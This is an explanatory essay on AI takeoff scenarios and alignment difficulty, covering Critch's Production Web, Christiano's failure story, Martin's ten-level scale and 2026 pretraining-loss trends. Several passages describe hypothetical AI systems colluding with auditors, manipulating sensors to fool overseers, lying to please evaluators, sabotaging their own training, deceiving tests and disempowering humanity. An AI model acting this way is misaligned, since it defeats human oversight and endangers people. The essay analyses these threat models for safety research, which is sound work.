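Disaster is easy to explain in a scenario with a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because once someone deploys the system, it gains abilities too quickly for anyone to respond. In a scenario without a jump, people use misaligned AI for years, try to repair it, and may live through *warning shots*, which are small or medium accidents that show something is wrong. The writer then has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying it, and the usual explanation is competition.

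### Flash Economy and Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote two scenarios that differ mainly in pace. In Flash Economy, a breakthrough lets several AI systems become superintelligent within months. Someone leaks or shares the technology quickly enough that no single group monopolises it. The systems divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting. Each runs a large part of some industry, with a goal something like maximising production and exchange.

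The first year seems wonderful. Many people get free housing, food and probably a basic income, and the systems shape the news to keep people pleased. By the second year everyone depends on the machine economy, and any state that tries to slow it down falls behind. By then the factories are too well defended for human opposition to matter. Eventually the systems use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

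Production Web ends the same way but more slowly. AI systems with narrow jobs, such as filling a gap in some market, gradually link up into a network that maximises output. Nobody plans this network or tests it as a whole. People can see over several years that they are losing control, so they have time to improve alignment methods or pass laws. Serious accidents are also likely along the way because the systems' goals are so crude. The scenario ends in extinction only if none of this stops it. Clarke and Martin concluded that this would require very strong competitive pressure, with companies capturing their regulators and too many people profiting to want to stop.

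In Flash Economy, there are also strong incentives not to interfere, because the systems bring large benefits early and no one is in charge of them. But these incentives only have to last a year or so. The systems might even be fairly easy to correct, in which case the disaster happens because nobody gets round to it.

This comparison shows what a gradual disaster would require, but not how likely one is. Someone who expects firms and states to race each other whatever the danger could find Production Web more likely than Flash Economy, even though Production Web depends on stronger competitive pressure. Martin was inclined to think that repeated disasters would change behaviour. In the second post, he compared a world that keeps deploying AI through worsening warning shots to an alternate history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where they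 offered a temporary advantage, and annihilated each other in the 1950s.

The comparison draws on an argument by the researcher Anders Sandberg about nuclear near misses. If the world had survived the Cold War mainly by luck, most histories that came close to war would have left no survivors to look back on them, so those who did survive should find few near misses in the years when arsenals were largest. Sandberg found roughly the opposite, and called it "weirdly reassuring". Martin took this as a sign that something pushes strongly away from the worst outcomes. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a slightly misaligned AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, may be making its owner rich.

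### Hackable alignment

Martin's second post identifies another unstated assumption in the scenarios, about how *hackable* alignment is. Alignment is hackable to the extent that short-term fixes, such as better oversight or a changed reward, can make systems behave well in every situation they will actually meet. Developers have to notice the misbehaviour early and find a fix that works.

Alignment is hackable to the extent that developers can fix problems as they arise. Hackability hardly matters after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because there is no time to repair anything. In a continuous takeoff it may decide the outcome, but more hackability isn't always safer. If alignment is highly hackable, the fixes keep working and things go well. If it is barely hackable, AI fails early and often, and people may stop building it. The dangerous case is in between, where repairs work for years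 and then stop working.

Christiano's "alignment failure story" describes that case. Developers train AI to make the world look good to human judges. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that don't correspond to any revenue. People respond by adding sensors and penalising collusion, which helps for a while and makes everyone feel safer. But as the systems grow more capable, controlling what the sensors record becomes easier than improving the world, and in the end the systems kill or disempower everyone who could interfere. Unlike a brain in a box, which would have to start from almost nothing, they don't need extraordinary abilities to do this, because people have already given them factories and drones.

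A competent early response to accidents can make things worse, because it may only postpone the failure until the systems are more powerful. A clumsy response brings a series of growing disasters that might lead to an international ban. Christiano remarked that in this story alignment is somewhat harder, and society handles AI more competently, than he expects.

Martin thought there was a strong case that, without new techniques, outer alignment would end up at this middle level. The best workable method at the time was to train AI on human judgements of its results, with other AI helping the judges. Such training rewards whatever looks good to the judges. Martin also allowed for a luckier outcome, in which the easiest ways to make AI capable are also the easiest to correct. Both possibilities depend on how hard alignment is, for which Martin later created a ten-level scale.

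### When a lead is enough

In the last of the seven scenarios, one system takes over although progress is continuous. Martin identifies the crucial step as a government or research group centralising research and gaining a strong lead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* puts the necessary lead at between 0.3 and 3 years. The argument is that a 30-year technological lead was not enough to overpower everyone else for much of history, but probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, progress 10 to 100 times faster would bring 30 years down to that range. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might still be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

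The weak point is that a leader's head start may shrink too. Suppose a project is one year ahead of its nearest rival and AI capability doubles every two years. The project is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If progress accelerates until capability doubles every three months and the rival is still a year behind, the leader will be four doublings ahead, or 16 times as capable. But if the rival speeds up equally, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable, and its head start shrinks to about six weeks.

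Which of these happens depends on how easily discoveries spread. In the MTAIR chapter, Martin and Eth expected rivals to keep up if copying is easier than inventing and if AI systems can readily exchange improvements. Secrecy, high fixed costs and the chance to reinvest profits in more hardware favour the leader. They thought a faster takeoff would usually also help the leader, because AI research would speed up more than the human institutions that might respond to it, although the size of this effect was very uncertain.

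## 2023 to 2026: language models and alignment difficulty

After 2021 Martin wrote less about the shape of takeoff and more about how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe. Posting as SammyDMartin on the Effective Altruism Forum in about 2022, Martin connected the two subjects and called Christiano's position "somewhat similar to my view". On this position, humanity faces a deadline because the first AI capable of taking over will be fatal if it is misaligned. But by then weaker AI may have helped with safety research, caused accidents that prompted a better response, or made takeover harder, so that an AI would need to be more capable to succeed. People could therefore postpone the deadline, but not indefinitely.

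### The ten levels

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Martin published *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. It expands on a thread by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, who described a spectrum of alignment difficulty from very easy to impossible. Martin ranked the levels by which technique would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world's situation and, ideally, to reduce the danger from other AI).

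| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful feedback from humans |
| 3 | Human feedback plus AI-written feedback for unusual cases |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps humans judge work they could not judge alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research has improved |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the AI's internal workings |
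| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI generalises |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Martin guessed that there were big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. At the time, companies were using methods somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

Language models gave Martin a reason to take seriously the possibility that alignment is easy, because a language model of any size might be best understood as a range of possible writers, with training merely selecting among them. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, which Martin published in September 2024, notes that a decade earlier the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be reinforcement learning combined with search. Systems trained that way towards a single goal seem harder to align than agents built from language models, whose reasoning is easier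 to follow. Martin drew no conclusion about continuity from this in either post.

Martin thought GPT-4 plausibly needed only level 2 or 3, but that a "GPT-4.5" might need level 5. Alignment difficulty could therefore jump between two versions of the same product even if capability rose smoothly, for example if the newer version had just become able to tell what its overseers would catch. Martin described the task as keeping alignment methods ahead of what the most capable systems require, which is harder when progress is fast, with or without a jump.

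### Oversight before and after a sharp left turn

At level 4 an AI behaves well only where training would penalise misbehaviour. Martin gave the example of an assistant that forecasts better than any human. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit. The true answer is yes, but the assistant says no, because the overseers would rather hear that and nobody can check the answer until the policy has taken effect. Human feedback would reward the lie, but overseers with good AI help might catch it.

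At level 6 the AI has a long-term goal and would avoid even that lie, since someone would eventually discover it. Developers have to look inside the system to identify that goal. At level 7 it also disguises its internal workings or sabotages its own training, but developers can still contain it and study how the misbehaviour arises.

All of this assumes that weaker systems fail in roughly the same ways as stronger ones, so that a method's success on one generation is evidence that it will work on the next. At Level 8, this assumption fails. Following the AI researcher Nate Soares, Martin supposed that AI takes a *sharp left turn* around human level, suddenly gaining new concepts and much greater generality. In the 2024 example, a company prevents deception in every system it builds up to human level, then applies the same methods to its most advanced one. That system develops a subtler form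 of deception, passes the tests and pursues its real goal outside them, and the company gets no second attempt.

A footnote to the 2023 post distinguishes this from progress that is merely very fast. If AI does a rapidly but continuously growing share of AI research, the result could be the "practical discontinuity" described in 2020. It would look almost identical to a sharp left turn from outside the laboratories, but developers could still have each system oversee a slightly stronger one.

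The difficulty level also depends on when a failure occurs. In one discussion, someone raised the possibility of an AI that follows a reasonable approximation of human wishes until it is well past human level, and only then goes wrong. Martin placed this at level 2 instead of level 8, because developers would by then have superhuman AI that more or less did as they asked, and they could ask it what even more capable AI would do. Level 8 requires behaviour to go wrong quickly and unpredictably at about human level.

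Martin applied the same test to a proposal for checking oversight methods by experiment. Martin commented that methods that passed such checks might work even if alignment was very difficult, unless progress involved a discontinuity so huge that success on weaker systems "tells you nothing useful" about stronger ones. Martin put the proposal at level 7 and kept it there after someone pointed out a slight misreading, because the experiments would still give some evidence about untested situations.

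### Whether difficulty and continuity are independent

Alignment difficulty can vary independently of whether AI progress is discontinuous. An AI that jumps far past human level but still does what its instructions plainly mean belongs at level 1 of Martin's scale. Alignment could also be impossible even if progress were smooth. Level 9 is the claim that nobody can align deep learning systems, and level 10 is the claim that nobody can align a superintelligence at all. Neither claim requires a sudden jump, yet Martin's table places both after the sharp left turn. The scale therefore has no natural place for someone who thinks jumps are very unlikely but that deep learning systems cannot be aligned.

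The pace of progress also matters at the easy end of the scale. Martin wrote in 2024 that levels 1 to 3 call for the kind of debugging, incident reporting and regulation that already exists for other software, "assuming that progress is not too rapid to keep up". A level 2 problem could still cause a catastrophe if nobody had time to fix it.

Stephen McAleese, another writer on alignment, suggested a second axis for how capable the AI has to be. Martin first replied that McAleese's version was better, but rejected it in the 2024 post. Martin argued that people who expect alignment to be hard also expect more danger from other developers' AI, and so think a protective AI must do more drastic things. Their estimates of alignment difficulty and required capability therefore tend to rise together.

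This is a stronger reason to expect most *people* to fall near a single line than to think the world must. The same objection applies to continuity, because level 8 combines claims about deception and suddenness, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other. If a laboratory found an AI sabotaging its own training, that would point to level 7, but it wouldn't show that the next system would be unrecognisably different.

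### Help from partly aligned AI

The 2024 post also changed what counts as success, requiring AI to stay aligned only long enough to do what Martin called *high-impact tasks*, rather than at every level of capability. These tasks reduce the overall risk, for example by securing software against any attacker, producing vaccines against biological weapons, or automating parts of alignment research.

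In a reply to a reader, Martin described how aligning one AI could help align a stronger one. Suppose level 4 oversight is enough to align an AI that can automate the inspection methods of level 6. Those methods could then make a stronger system safe, and that system could strengthen cyber defences and expose misaligned AI on the internet. Martin rated the real difficulty in this case as 4, because humans only had to manage the first step themselves. After a sharp left turn, there would be no intermediate system to help. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* contains a similar argument, in which GPT-5 helps align GPT-6.

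In a 2024 discussion about competition, Martin also saw no strong default toward or away from disaster in a world where everyone had obedient AI. Martin was disputing the idea that people would by default hand over control to their AI because anyone who refused would fall behind, and that competition among the AIs would then destroy everything people valued. Martin went back to Production Web, the story of automated companies that use up the resources people need, and argued that regulators in that world would have AI too. A politician could ask an AI strategist whether the process would kill everyone within twenty years and campaign on the answer. Police could arrest people who traded with rogue systems. The leading projects might join forces early, or someone might have built in off switches.

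Martin judged that each of these safeguards was "more or less independent" and more than 1% likely. That threshold is low, since seven independent safeguards with a 1% chance each would give only about a 7% chance that at least one appears. At 20% each, the chance would be 79%. The safeguards also aren't fully independent, because several rely on honest advice from AI. The politician's question resembles the one about the budget deficit. At level 4, an AI might well lie about what will happen in twenty years, because nobody can check. Martin's reply is persuasive if alignment is easy or oversight already works, but much less so otherwise.

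Martin conceded most of this, writing that things "get dicey the faster takeoff is and the harder alignment is", because humans would then have to manage without the help. Martin also assumed in the reply that there would be no sharp left turn. Elsewhere, Martin answered a comparison of humans facing a superintelligence to a chimpanzee playing chess against Garry Kasparov by giving the chimpanzee a chess computer. Martin added that such scenarios usually assumed a moderate or slow takeoff, with AI of intermediate power along the way. By 2024 this assumption supported a claim about politics as well as the claim about supervising AI that it had supported in 2020.

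In the governance work, pace means how soon transformative AI arrives rather than how continuous progress is. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke, compares three strategies according to these timelines and how hard alignment is. Cooperative development works best with long timelines and easier alignment. A race for strategic advantage becomes more viable with shorter timelines or moderate difficulty, particularly if international cooperation looks unlikely, but it is itself the riskiest of the three. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short, although it is the least likely to succeed. Either a smooth or a sudden takeoff could follow an early arrival, so continuity matters to the comparison only insofar as it affects how hard alignment is.

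In replies to readers around December 2024, Martin explained that the recommendations assume certainty about both variables. Uncertainty would strengthen the case for a moratorium, especially for anyone who gave hard alignment or short timelines a substantial chance. But if alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium would be "the worst of all worlds", since careful developers could lose their lead and the chance to build defences. These replies are Martin's latest known statements relevant to takeoff.

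### Investment without an economic boom

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that the huge investment already made in AI was evidence for the gradual view. Someone who expects a series of increasingly useful systems has reason to predict such spending before AI becomes superhuman, while someone who expects AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman in one leap has no particular reason to. Greenblatt put the strength of this evidence at only about two to one, which would lower a 50% probability of a sudden leap to 33% and a 90% probability to about 82%.

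That seems about right, because investment is evidence of how much people expect weaker AI to be worth, which was the subject of Christiano's second premise in 2018. Investment is weaker evidence about whether the last steps to AGI will be small. Greenblatt expected a takeoff of six months to a few years, but still saw about a 10% chance that a sudden gain equal to at least two years of progress would come before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one would come before AI became vastly superhuman.

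Economic growth is less favourable to Christiano. In a thread on a page of short posts by Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, a commenter asked what evidence from the last eight years should have changed anyone's mind. World output had not doubled in four years or in one, so takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun. Somebody replied that it had begun under conditions that nobody used to model, with AI that is not fully general but beats most people in some areas and already speeds up programming and mathematics. The response was that Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived. If takeoff has started while the economy still looks ordinary, Christiano would call it fast.

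Both arguments could be right, since investors spend money years before the returns appear in output. A boom before AGI would confirm Christiano's forecast, and AGI without one would count heavily against it. Neither result would settle whether AI *capability* had grown smoothly.

### A faster fall in pretraining loss

Measured AI progress has sped up. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Horizons used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for more recent models they doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason in text before answering. One of its four measures, a set of unusual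 programming problems with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, and a single straight trend fitted it best.

Evidence of a sharper change appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text after *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn from a very large body of data. The usual measure is loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

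Martin's definition in *Modelling Continuous Progress* counts a switch to a new growth mode as discontinuous, even if it shows up only as a step in the rate of change. Taken at face value, the two lines show such a step, but two lines fitted to a smooth curve would show one too. The curve e^t, for example, has no break, yet its average slope between t = 3 and t = 4 is more than five times that between t = 0 and t = 3. To tell a real step from gradual acceleration, one would have to know whether the fall was already getting faster before 2026, and OpenAI published figures for only 13 models.

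In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offered a fairly ordinary explanation for the change. It coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that it already had. gw treated this as the default explanation but didn't claim that it was definitely true. If it is right, the old rate was artificially slow and the new one is partly catching up. The rate really did jump, but it would be odd to call this a new growth mode, because the backlog of research will run out.

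Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but, METR reported in December, two broad capability measures did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

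Martin's definition concerns AI capability, so the loss figures alone don't meet it. They are better described as a break in one company's pretraining trend, with a plausible temporary cause. A faster rate would be stronger evidence of a new growth mode if it lasted after the backlog was gone and also appeared in capability. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Even such a burst could be continuous in Martin's sense if AI's share of the research grew gradually.
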